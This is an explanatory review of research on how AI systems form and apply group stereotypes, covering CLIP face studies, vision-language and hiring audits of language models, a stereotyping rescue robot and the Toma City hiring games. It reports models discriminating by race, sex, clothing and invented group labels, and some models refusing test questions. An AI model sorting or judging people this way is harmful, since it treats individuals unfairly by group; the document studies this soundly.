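An AI system assessing a stranger, like a person doing the same, may have little to go on except a face, an outfit or a name. A chatbot's expectations about groups come from pictures people have posted and things they have written, not from meeting people itself. These expectations are therefore where the content of people's judgments is most likely to carry over.

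### From captions to traits

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a simple example of the mechanism. It is a vision-language model, meaning it handles both pictures and text, and it learned from a vast number of captioned pictures from the internet. One half of CLIP turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length.

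Training adjusts both halves until the list for each picture points in nearly the same direction as the list for its caption, and away from the lists for other captions. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how well they match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A model can learn a stereotype that no caption states. If captions of people in suits often include "successful", while captions of people in torn jackets often include "struggling", then a suit helps the model match pictures to captions, and training strengthens the link. The model will then place a new picture of someone in a suit close to the phrase "a successful person", although it has no information about that person's career. It learns similar links for skin colour, wrinkles and smiles if captions vary with them. The resulting prior is an average of what people chose to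 photograph and mention, which may be far from how the people in the pictures behave.

Language models learn similar associations from text alone, because they predict words from the words around them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites work by Caliskan and colleagues in which word embeddings placed men's names closer to career words and women's names closer to family words. A chatbot that reads images can inherit associations from both captions and text. Its developers then usually train it further to give answers people approve of, which may change its answers without removing the associations.

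### Separating the face from the photograph

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of whether a model responds to race, sex or age. If young people smile more in photographs, a model that links smiles with warmth will seem to favour young people. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* by using computer-generated faces. They started with 100 faces and made six versions of each (Asian, black and white, as a man and as a woman), keeping the versions otherwise as alike as possible. They then made 30 pictures of each version, varying age, smile, lighting or pose one at a time, for a total of 18,000 pictures.

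To measure how strongly CLIP linked a face with a trait such as friendliness, they calculated

trait score = cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person").

The subtraction matters because even the neutral sentence matched Asian women better than it matched other groups, and it matched black men less well. The trait words came from research on how people judge each other, including the warmth and competence scales.

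Race, sex and age all affected the scores, but smiling affected them more than age did, and lighting about as much as age. The largest differences were between individual faces of the same race and sex. Smiling mostly raised the scores for favourable traits and lowered those for unfavourable ones, as it would with human observers. Lighting and pose raised or lowered both kinds of score together, so they seem to affect how easily CLIP processes a face, not just how nice the person looks.

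CLIP gave frowning black women the lowest competence scores of any group and smiling black women the highest. But frowning black women also scored lowest on seven of the eight dimensions, including one made up of unfavourable words, such as those for dishonesty, so CLIP's scores for them were not simply unfavourable.

CLIP's judgments also match human stereotypes imperfectly. In an earlier study, human raters saw white women as less warm in middle age than in youth, whereas CLIP showed this drop for black women but not for white women. In two collections of real photographs, the age patterns for black women were much less clear. Hausladen and colleagues attribute this to uncontrolled differences in expression and lighting. That is plausible, but the photographs a deployed system would process also have such differences, so the pattern may matter less for them. The researchers tested only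 one version of CLIP, and the generated faces differed slightly in brightness between groups.

### Clothes

Image-reading chatbots can answer questions about a person directly. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, generated 500 faces and changed one thing at a time, such as the hair, glasses, tattoos or clothes. They showed the pictures to six open models and made each one choose between the words in 25 pairs, such as "competent" and "incompetent". They asked each question in four orderings, because models can favour whichever answer comes first, and with three random repeats.

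Clothing shifted the answers most. For thin people, business clothes raised the share of favourable answers by 9 percentage points from the original picture, while worn or torn clothes lowered it by 18. For obese people, business clothes raised it by 17 points and worn or torn clothes lowered it by 14. But the original pictures showed only the head and shoulders, and the clothing pictures showed the whole body. This difference could have changed the answers, and even plain casual clothes raised the favourable share slightly. Comparing one outfit with another is therefore safer. The gap between business clothes and worn or torn clothes was about 28 points for thin people and 30 for obese people.

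Sex mattered far less. Kolli and colleagues report a spread between men and women that corresponds to an average gap of about 6 points. The spread for race was slightly larger, but it covers five groups, so it doesn't convert to a single gap in the same way. The spreads for age and body type were about twice as large as those for sex or race.

The size of the clothing effect is less alarming when the questions are considered separately. Changes in appearance affected answers most when the choice was between "stylish" and "unstylish", which is a question about clothes, and second most when it was between "wealthy" and "poor". Answers about honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness hardly changed. People still judge competence by clothes even after learning that everyone they see earns the same. Nobody seems to have tested whether these models would make the same mistake if given that information.

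The models also couldn't decline to answer, which would often have been sensible. All six were fairly small. Appearance affected the newer of two models from Google's Gemma family less than the older one, although the drop was smaller for answers about wealth and style than for answers about personality.

### The same photograph with another face

Larger models react to faces too. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made ten versions of each of 48 real photographs of people at work, changing only the face to vary race and sex. They tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of 2025.

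When models had to say which of two versions of a person earned more, they tended to choose men over women. They often chose white men, and they chose nearly every other group over black women. When asked which person a user would feel more comfortable approaching, the models favoured women. Gemini's income answers were nearly unanimous in 79% of the pairings between groups, compared with 3% for its answers about safety.

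Even a small assumed difference could produce such lopsided results. When two pictures are identical except for the face, nothing else distinguishes the two people, so a model that estimates men earn 1% more could choose the man every time. Men do earn more than women on average in many countries, so the guess about income may even be accurate on average. The results leave out about 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

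The form of the question could reverse the result. GPT-5 tended to choose men as the more educated in a direct comparison, but gave women slightly higher education levels when it saw one picture at a time. This is hard to explain if the model simply applies one fixed stereotype about education.

A third task came closer to a real decision. The models recommended a salary based on a portrait and a short biography with the name and pronouns removed. Changing the face could change the recommendation for the same biography. The gaps were largest for chief executives, and in other occupations they sometimes shrank or reversed. Such gaps are harder to justify in a recommended salary than in a guess about income. Even if women do earn less on average, that is no reason to offer a particular woman less, and doing so would help perpetuate the pay gap.

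### Passing a bias test

Because users object to stereotypes, developers train their models to avoid them. Xuechunzi Bai, who also led the Toma City experiments, tested how much bias remains after this training. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests, and it did well. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to tell which of two people had done something, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

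Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. People who sincerely support equality often still show a bias on it. A chatbot's reaction time means little, so the researchers gave each model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels next to each word. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones.

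In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided which of two roles each should get. GPT-4 was more likely to send the candidate with a black-sounding name to the secretarial job and the one with a white-sounding name to the executive job. Given a married couple called Julia and Ben, it tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in each test, although the decisions were less biased than the word associations. The models refused about 20% of the decision questions and none of the word lists.

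The word lists probably exaggerate racial bias. "Black" and "white" are also colours that have long stood for bad and good, and a model that pairs "tragic" with "black" may be repeating that symbolism. The bias was smaller when the lists used African or Arab names, and there was none for Asian or Hispanic names. The workshop and job decisions are better evidence because they don't depend on colour words, but they force the model to give someone the better role.

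Psychologists call associations "implicit" when people can't easily control them or may not know they have them. In these tests of AI models, the word means that a bias appears when the question doesn't look like a test of bias. This still matters in practice because users are much more likely to ask who should run a workshop than whether women are bad managers. Bai and colleagues ran the tests in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now several generations old.

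### Hiring audits

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them matched applications under different names and counting the replies. In an experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American firms, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with white-sounding names than for those with black-sounding names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) cite this figure as a human baseline and give 14 language models the employer's role. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their names sounded black or white, and most also judged pairs that differed by sex.

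Other audits test how models score résumés, choose whom to interview or estimate pay. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked them to choose between interviewing "Mr. X" and an equally qualified "Ms. X". *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers both hiring and pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that differed in sex and ethnic group.

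| Audit | Task | Result by sex | Result by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Score a résumé | Women 0.45 points higher | Black men 0.30 points below white men |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Callback, yes or no | Men ahead by 1.92 percentage points | White names ahead by 2.12 |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Callback, yes or no | No gap, or women ahead by up to 5.80 | No gap, or black names ahead by up to 3.01 |
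| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose Mr. or Ms. | Women chosen 1.4% to 87.3% of the time, depending on the model | Not tested |
| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Hire and set pay | Women up to three times as likely to be hired, but at lower pay | Not tested |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men 0.98% to 2.82% higher | Less consistent between models |

These results don't support a general claim that AI discriminates against women and minorities, or that it now favours them. Most of the gaps in the yes-or-no audit are also small. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different answers in only 5.8% of the pairs that differed by race, and the black candidate got the callback in about a third of those.

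Gao and colleagues emphasise the change over time. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names, but no model from 2024 onwards did so significantly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. They suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in human writing and then became more precise. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it, and GPT-3.5 is their only model from before 2024. Two Llama models that Meta released four months apart also differed more than the trend would suggest. The small one favoured black names by 3.01 points, while the large one had almost no gap.

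These gaps probably reflect how developers trained the models rather than anything the models learned about which groups make better employees. The direction of the preference reversed from one release to the next, and the job market didn't change nearly that much between 2023 and 2024.

Changes over time can't explain all of the disagreement, because GPT-3.5 favoured women when it scored résumés and men when it gave yes-or-no answers. Developers do update models without renaming them, so the versions may have differed, but the task also seems to matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical care differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and switching between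 rating and ranking the applicants had about as large an effect as changing the names.

Many of the results that favour women come from asking models whether to hire someone or how qualified the person is. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an audit by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions, and another in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. When asked about pay, models tend to favour men. Perhaps developers have trained models to avoid turning women down but have focused less on salaries. The choice between Mr. and Ms. doesn't fit this pattern, though, since most of the six models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

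Stereotypes about kinds of work may be more persistent than a preference for either sex. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women half the time. The models still steered men towards jobs such as construction and women towards personal care, and most of them recommended women for lower-paid jobs. An audit that counted only how many women got an interview would have missed this.

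The wording of a résumé or job advertisement can matter as much as the candidate's sex. In the salary audit by Keita and colleagues, the men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and the women's contained words such as "empathetic", as real descriptions often do. When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, some models still estimated a higher salary for the résumé with a man's name, title and pronouns. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap in salary estimates, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the job advertisement instead. Six small models gave women lower scores when the advertisement used words such as "competitive", and gave candidates who weren't white lower scores when it asked for "seamless cultural fit".

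Telling a model to be fair may not prevent bias. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates. An employer who has checked a model only with a short, simple prompt therefore doesn't know how it will behave in a real hiring system.

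### What a name leaves out

Text-only tests use names, pronouns and dialect in place of visible features such as skin colour, but these are imperfect substitutes. Keita and colleagues note that a name also suggests education, income and citizenship. A model that marks down a distinctively black name may therefore be reacting partly to class. To avoid these associations, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used "Mr." and "Ms." instead of first names, although these labels may make it more obvious that the question is about sex. A model that ignores names in a text-only test might also still react to a photograph.

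The models may also fail to infer what researchers expect. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group behind a sample of their profiles, which included affiliations and languages as well as names. The models identified the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic profiles almost every time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the white ones only 8%. They mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing "black" and "white" résumés may therefore amount to comparing a black candidate with one of no stated race.

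Dialect is closer to what an observer would notice in person, because people hear an accent before they know much else about a speaker. Keita and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, even though nothing stated their race. But written dialect leaves out the sound of a voice and adds clues about schooling and formality. None of these tests can show how a model responds to darker or lighter skin, or to a face and a name that suggest different groups.

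### A robot that stereotypes on purpose

Wagner wrote *Robots that Stereotype* with rescue work in mind, where a robot needs to know quickly whether it is helping a firefighter or a paramedic.

1. It interacts with a person several times and stores their visible features, the actions they chose and how well things turned out.
2. It compares the stored actions and outcomes of different people. If A and B are the sets for two people, the distance between them is (|A ∪ B| − |A ∩ B|) / |A ∪ B|, the share of all their entries that they don't have in common.
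3. It merges the closest models, again and again, until none are closer than a fixed threshold. A merged model keeps an action if at least half of the models behind it contain that action. Each model left at the end is a stereotype.
4. It builds a decision tree, a sequence of questions such as "Is the uniform blue?", that leads from a person's features to one of the stereotypes.
5. When it meets a stranger, it follows the tree, predicts what the stranger will do, and corrects the prediction as it watches.

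The robot first sorts people by what they do, and only then looks for visible features that predict which group someone is in. CLIP, by contrast, is trained on captions, with no record of how anyone behaved.

In a simulation with 20 partners, the robot using stereotypes needed an average of 4.45 interactions to model a new partner with 80% accuracy, compared with 10.2 without them. The advantage appeared only after it had met about seven partners, because it had to learn the categories first.

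Wagner also tested a real Nao robot in a game where it had to choose a tool to match its partner's. One person played all the partners, using costumes, wigs and false beards. The robot could look at the uniform, hair and headgear, and ask about age, sex and skin colour. After meeting five people of each type, it chose correctly every time using only the colour of the uniform, the feature its tree ranked highest.

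Wagner's setup made accurate stereotypes easy to learn. Everyone in a firefighter's uniform chose firefighting tools unless he had made them an exception, and he assigned sex and skin colour at random, so neither helped predict which tools a person would choose. In a town where most firefighters were men, the same algorithm could have learned to use sex as a cue to someone's job. But when the robot can see the uniform, it can ignore sex with little or no loss of accuracy. If smoke or darkness hides the uniform, sex becomes a useful cue again, and the robot may rely on it.

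A uniform is legitimate evidence because employers give it to people who do a particular job, and because the robot uses it only to predict what that job requires. It would be much weaker evidence of whether a particular firefighter is brave or competent. Worn-out clothes are weaker evidence still, because nobody assigns them to people based on competence. A uniform can still mislead (Wagner's example is a guest at a costume party), so the robot has to keep watching what the person does.

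Exceptions hurt the robot's performance for longer when they came early. When two of the first three simulated firefighters behaved unusually, its success rate fell from 98% to 28% and had recovered only to 64% by the fifteenth partner. When the exceptions came near the end, the success rate was back to 76% almost immediately. At one point, the robot also learned to treat a beard as the best sign of a firefighter, because every firefighter it had encountered happened to have one. In Wagner's experience, exposure to a wider variety of people gets rid of such rules.

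Wagner accepts that accuracy doesn't settle which features a robot should use. He thinks a rescue robot should treat bloodstains as a sign that someone needs help, and that it clearly shouldn't use race to decide whom to save. He leaves open whether it should use age and sex, because people have often rescued women and children first, and a robot that learns how to behave from people might learn to do the same.

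## How AI systems learn new group expectations from experience

Wagner's robot learned its rule about bearded firefighters from its own encounters, not from human beliefs about beards, so it is a small example of the process of judging by appearance carrying over to AI. To study this process without the influence of human stereotypes, researchers invent groups that have no history. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, did this in 2021 with agents that learned by trial and error. Wu and colleagues have since done it with language models.

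### Purple and teal rowers

In the DeepMind simulation, six players try to cross a river to reach apples. Each boat needs two rowers, who can either paddle or flail. The boat goes fastest when both paddle. Flailing is slow but works whatever the partner does, and anyone who paddles next to a flailer receives a small penalty. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which paddling is cooperation and flailing is defection. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so a player's main problem is finding a partner who will paddle.

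Every player is purple or teal, which is easy to see. Each also wears a badge, a pattern of four pixels that identifies the player for one episode of two or eight races. Before each race, the players have time to walk around and choose a boat. An agent can choose its partner by colour or by remembering which badges belonged to good rowers.

The learning agents trained with communities of 20 bots whose behaviour was fixed. In each community, ten bots paddled and ten flailed, and ten were purple and ten teal. The communities differed only in the overlap between colour and behaviour, which had eleven levels. At the middle level, half the bots of each colour paddled, so colour did not predict behaviour. At the two extremes, every bot of one colour paddled and every bot of the other flailed. After training, each agent played 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to how they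 rowed.

An agent trained in a setting where purple bots paddle is right to prefer purple bots in its first race with strangers. But by the last race, it has had a chance to see how these particular strangers paddle.

### What choosing by colour costs

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues calculated the expected payoffs of different ways of choosing in a simplified version of the game. R is the payoff when both partners cooperate, S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector, k is the number of races, and ρ is the chance that the first partner cooperates. Their example uses R = 3, S = 0 and ρ = 0.5. With eight races, the totals are as follows.

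- An agent that chooses by colour and always cooperates, whatever its partner does, earns k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S) = 8 × 1.5 = 12.
- An agent that chooses by colour but leaves any partner who defects earns kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)^k)(R − S), or about 21. The first term, 24, is what it would earn if every partner cooperated. The agent expects to meet just under one defector before it finds a cooperator, and each defector costs it 3.
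- An agent that chooses its first partner by colour, watches everyone during the first race, and picks only cooperators from then on earns (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S = 21 + 1.5 = 22.5.
- An agent that knows from the start who will cooperate earns kR = 24.

Most of the gain comes from leaving a partner who has just defected, which is the simplest use of individual evidence. Watching everyone else adds only 1.5 more. With two races instead of eight, the four totals are 3, 3.75, 4.5 and 6, so learning about individuals helps less because there is less time to use the knowledge.

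The gain also depends on how informative colour is. At ρ = 0.5, choosing by colour is no better than guessing. At ρ = 0.9, an agent that used only colour would earn 21.6 over eight races and one that watched everyone would earn 23.7, so the gain falls from 10.5 to 2.1. In the most extreme communities, the gain disappears because colour identifies every cooperator. An agent that trains there has no reason to learn to read badges, so it lacks that skill when colour stops working.

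### How much the agents relied on colour

The researchers used two learning algorithms and built agents with and without a memory component, for a total of 176 agents. To measure how each one chose, they counted how often it shared a boat with purple cooperators (PC), purple defectors (PD), teal cooperators (TC) and teal defectors (TD). They then calculated a discrimination index,

D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|.

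The first two terms grow when an agent favours a colour, and the last two grow when it favours a way of rowing. Suppose an agent rows 50 races: 20 with purple cooperators, 20 with purple defectors, five with teal cooperators and five with teal defectors. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. If it had instead rowed 20 times with cooperators of each colour and five times with defectors of each colour, the index would be −30. An agent that chooses at random should score between −10 and 10 in 95% of cases, and one that chooses only by colour should score between 28 and 48.

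| Memory | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

The lowest figure, 4.6, is higher than random choice should produce, even though it is well inside the range from −10 to 10. That range is for a single agent, whereas the figures in the table are averages, apparently over both algorithms and all eleven training communities. An average over dozens of agents choosing at random should be within a couple of points of zero. The averages also combine very different scores, because the index rose roughly in a straight line with the bias of the training community. In the one condition plotted in the main paper, agents from an unbiased community scored slightly below zero in the last race, while agents from highly biased ones always scored above zero. Some agents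 from the most extreme communities chose by colour almost as consistently as possible.

Only the agents with memory relied less on colour in the last race than in the first. Even they behaved more like the agent that earns 12 in the calculation than the one that earns 21. They had enough information to find the cooperators, but none of them used it consistently.

Agents that had trained on eight races also relied less on colour than those that had trained on two. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings weaken the incentive to discriminate. The payoff formulas support this only for agents that can remember their partners. But agents without memory, which can't use what they learned about a partner in an earlier race, also had a first-race index about half as large after training on eight races as after training on two, so something else about the longer episodes must have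 contributed.

The straight-line relationship was also unexpected. An agent that maximises its reward should always choose purple even if only six in ten purple bots paddle, so a slight bias in the community should have about the same effect as a strong one. The researchers suggest that the agents were hedging, because each episode included only five of the 20 bots and the more cooperative colour could easily be the worse choice in any one of them. The straight-line relationship means that reducing bias in a training community helps even if some bias remains.

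These agents learned a real pattern and kept applying it where it no longer held. Language models can start to treat groups differently even when there is no pattern to learn.

### Hiring in Toma City

In a later version of the Toma City game by Bai and colleagues, 1,310 American adults acted as hiring consultants instead of asking strangers for favours. Over 40 rounds, they filled vacancies for 20 kinds of job, each time choosing between one Tufa, one Aima, one Reku and one Weki. They learned straight away whether each hire had succeeded, and earned more money for better hires. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the participants didn't know this.

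The jobs were of four types, based on how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are associated with both, lawyers mainly with competence, childcare aides mainly with warmth, and janitors with little of either. This lets a player match each group to a different type of job instead of favouring one group for all of them. A player who found that Rekus did well as custodians, for example, might then hire them as dishwashers and cashiers without having seen a Reku do either job.

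One participant gave most of the doctor-like jobs to Aimas, the lawyer-like ones to Tufas, the caring ones to Wekis and the janitor-like ones to Rekus. Afterwards, the participant rated Aimas as trustworthy and competent, Tufas as competent but not trustworthy, Wekis as trustworthy but not competent, and Rekus as neither. Not everyone showed such a clear pattern, but on average, people who made their own choices hired less evenly and formed more distinct impressions of the groups than people who watched the mayor hire at random.

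Wu and colleagues, who include Bai, gave the same task to language models. Each model read the instructions, chose an applicant, saw the result and moved on to the next vacancy, with its earlier choices and results still in the conversation. They ran the game 30 times for each model and prompt style, and compared the models with Bai's human participants.

### Measuring how far groups are sorted

Wu and colleagues measure the sorting with a stratification index. For each group, they take the shares of its hires that went to the four types of job and calculate the entropy,

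H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share that went to each type. Entropy measures how evenly the hires are spread. It is 2 if a group's hires are split equally between the four types, and 0 if they are all of one type. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, averaged over all runs of the game.

Suppose a group gets ten jobs. If seven are of one type and the other three are each of a different type, the group contributes 0.64 to the average. If eight are of one type and two are of another, it contributes 1.28. Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because ten hires rarely divide evenly by chance.

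People scored 0.84. The leading models of the time all scored higher, averaging 1.39. OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason at length before answering, scored 1.83 out of a maximum of 2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered directly. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest model score, 0.89, when it wrote out its reasoning, and its margin of error included the human score.

Models sorted people similarly when Wu and colleagues changed the story. They averaged 1.13 when assigning refugees from four small ethnic groups to Canadian cities, and 1.26 when sending conscripts from four clans to numbered military camps. The camps had no associations with warmth or competence, so the models don't need familiar occupations to sort people. These versions also offered no points and only told the models to make successful placements. Two models that worked through a tool, as LLM agents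 do, still scored 1.11 and 1.42 in the hiring game.

A low score on the index doesn't show that every group had a fair chance of being hired. A model that gave all 40 jobs to Tufas would score 0, because the Tufas would be spread evenly over the four types of job and the other groups would have no hires to count.

Within every model family, newer and larger models sorted significantly more. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, when both answered directly. But newer models do better on BBQ, a standard set of questions about human stereotypes, so a developer who relied on BBQ would conclude that the problem was shrinking.

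Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results, while weaker ones choose more randomly. If so, the older models seemed fairer only because they made less use of earlier results in the game. All the leading models in the experiment date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

### New associations or old ones?

If a model gave doctors' jobs to Tufas in every run, it might be reacting to the sound of the name or its position in the list. To check, Wu and colleagues compared the mix of jobs each group received in different runs. Their measure is 0 if a group always gets the same mix, and rises the more the mix varies between runs. It averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. Early luck therefore mostly determined which jobs each group got, for both models and people.

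The exception seems to be Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly. It scored 0.30, while every other combination of model and prompt scored at least 0.45. In a further check, the researchers asked models to fill single vacancies with no history to go on, 400 times for each combination. They concluded from the low stratification index of these choices that the models had no associations to begin with. Claude's score was 0.23, just under the 0.25 for random hiring.

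The chance figure of 0.25 is for 40 hires. With 400 hires spread fairly evenly over the groups, chance should produce only about 0.02. Claude probably started with some associations between the invented names and the jobs, which may have contributed to its very high stratification score. Its results also varied much more from run to run when it wrote out its reasoning. The evidence from most other models is stronger.

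Wu and colleagues also replaced the invented groups with white, black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that American stereotypes link to each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted about as much as before, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52. But the same groups now tended to get the same jobs in every run, which lowered the consistency measure to between 0.14 and 0.30. The models were mostly repeating human associations. The two kinds of carry-over therefore produce about the same amount of sorting, and an auditor could not tell them apart from a single run.

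### Does the sorting cost anything?

In the standard game, a consultant can expect 36 successes in 40 hires whatever she does. If a Tufa does well as a doctor, hiring another Tufa for that job is a sensible way to earn points. No other group could improve on a 90% success rate by more than ten percentage points, and finding out whether one did would take many hires. On this view, the models were following their instructions, and a high stratification score does not indicate a mistake. This view also helps explain why simulated agents that follow Thompson sampling sort groups too.

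The objection is right about the points, although a Reku who would have made a good doctor never gets the chance. But the objection assumes that nearly every hire succeeds, so Wu and colleagues changed that.

The researchers lowered everyone's chance of success to 10%. A consultant who sticks with one group now sees it fail nine times out of ten, which is a good reason to try the others. Most models explored more, so the high success rate in the original test explains part of its result. But only GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 writing out its reasoning scored below random hiring. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 when it reasoned first. Sticking with a group that keeps failing is much harder to defend than sticking with one that succeeds, although it lost no points on average because all the groups were equally likely to succeed.

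A uniform 10% chance of success is no more realistic than 90%, so the researchers asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the chances of success. With these varied chances, GPT-4o, which had been the fairest model in the 10% version, scored 0.82 when answering directly and 0.60 when reasoning, so some of the sorting returned.

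In another version, the groups really did differ. Each group had a 90% chance of success at one type of job, and chances of 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. Always hiring the best group for the job would produce about three more successes in 40 rounds than choosing at random. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini after the game which group was most likely to succeed at each type of job, the models named the right group 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Doubling the game to 80 rounds, and telling the models about it, made no difference.

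The task was close to impossible, so the models' failure to explore is less serious than it sounds. In 40 rounds, a consultant has about ten vacancies of each type, so she can try each group only two or three times per type. If she then named the group with the best record, she would be right about a third of the time, or about 39% of the time after 80 rounds. The models fell somewhat short of what careful exploration could have achieved. But thorough exploration would have been a poor strategy in the 40-round game, because trying every group twice for one type of job would leave only about two vacancies of that type.

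The result shows that the models' beliefs about the groups were unreliable, which would matter if someone later used them for another purpose. In the standard game, Wu and colleagues measured only the models' choices. People in the human version rated the groups afterwards, so there is more direct evidence that they formed stereotypes and not just hiring habits.

### Adding information about individuals

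Real applications contain more than a group label, so Wu and colleagues added each person's age, education or both to the refugee version. The stratification index fell by an average of 0.43 with age, 0.59 with education and 0.70 with both. Most models came close to the score for random placement, especially when they reasoned first, but Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7.

The models may have switched from sorting by ethnic group to sorting by other traits, although the most natural reading is that individual evidence displaces group expectations, as it should. The program assigned ages and education levels at random, and the paper doesn't describe any link between them and success, but the models could still have used them to explain the results. A model that stopped sending Udi refugees to the north might have started sending older people there instead, and the index would have improved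 because it measures only sorting by ethnic group.

The effect of irrelevant details supports this suspicion. Adding hair colour, which included green and purple, lowered the index by 0.25. Adding tattoo shape lowered it by 0.44, about as much as adding age did. Wu and colleagues emphasise that relevant features such as education lower the index more, which was true on average. But a triangular tattoo is no reason to judge someone less by their ethnic group, unless the model is now judging them by the tattoo.

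This version only partly answers the objection. It shows that models sort less by group when they know more about each person, but not that they treat people more fairly overall. Two of the leading models continued to sort by group even with the added information.

### Paying for exploration

Making models' choices more random did little to reduce how much they sorted groups, although too little exploration may be a cause of the sorting. Wu and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model more likely to pick words other than its first choice, to 1.5 for four models. Only Qwen's score fell significantly, and it was still 0.91. A model that gives nearly all its probability to choosing another Tufa will usually choose one even at a higher temperature. Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering lowered most scores in the standard game, but often not significantly.

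The researchers tried three appeals to fairness. They told models to "try to be fair", described Toma City as a place that valued diversity, or told models that they themselves valued equality and fairness. Each appeal sometimes reduced sorting, but not nearly as much as changing the model's goal did. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to respond when given the third appeal.

The most effective change was a bonus for variety. On top of the usual point for a successful hire, the model earned

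1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group for that type of job).

The first Tufa hired for a doctor-like job earned an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost every model spread the groups across jobs more evenly than random hiring would, and more evenly than people offered the same bonus did. Only Gemini kept sorting the groups into different jobs.

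The bonus is large. If ten vacancies of one type all go to one group, the bonuses add up to 2.9 points. If the four groups share them as evenly as possible, the total is 6.7. Over the whole game, hiring evenly earns about 15 extra points, compared with about 36 for successful hires. The result shows that models respond to a clear and generous incentive. It is weaker evidence about whether they learned that the groups were equal, because a model can collect the bonus by hiring from each group in turn and ignoring how anyone performs.

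Bai and colleagues compared effects on people's choices and beliefs in a second experiment with 807 participants. They tested three changes: a diversity bonus, a lower chance of success, and travel restrictions that made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time. All three made hiring more even, by fairly similar amounts. They also made people's impressions of the groups more alike, but the lower chance of success had about twice as much effect on impressions as either of the others. Hiring from every group doesn't fully remove a stereotype, at least not within 40 rounds.

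When groups really do differ, a diversity bonus can reduce the number of successful hires by discouraging correct choices. Wu and colleagues found this in a test where a hidden rule matched each group to one type of job. An employer who doesn't know whether the groups differ can't tell in advance whether the bonus will correct a false belief or override a true one. To get around this, the employer could reward variety early on and reduce the bonus as evidence builds up, but the experiments kept the same formula throughout.

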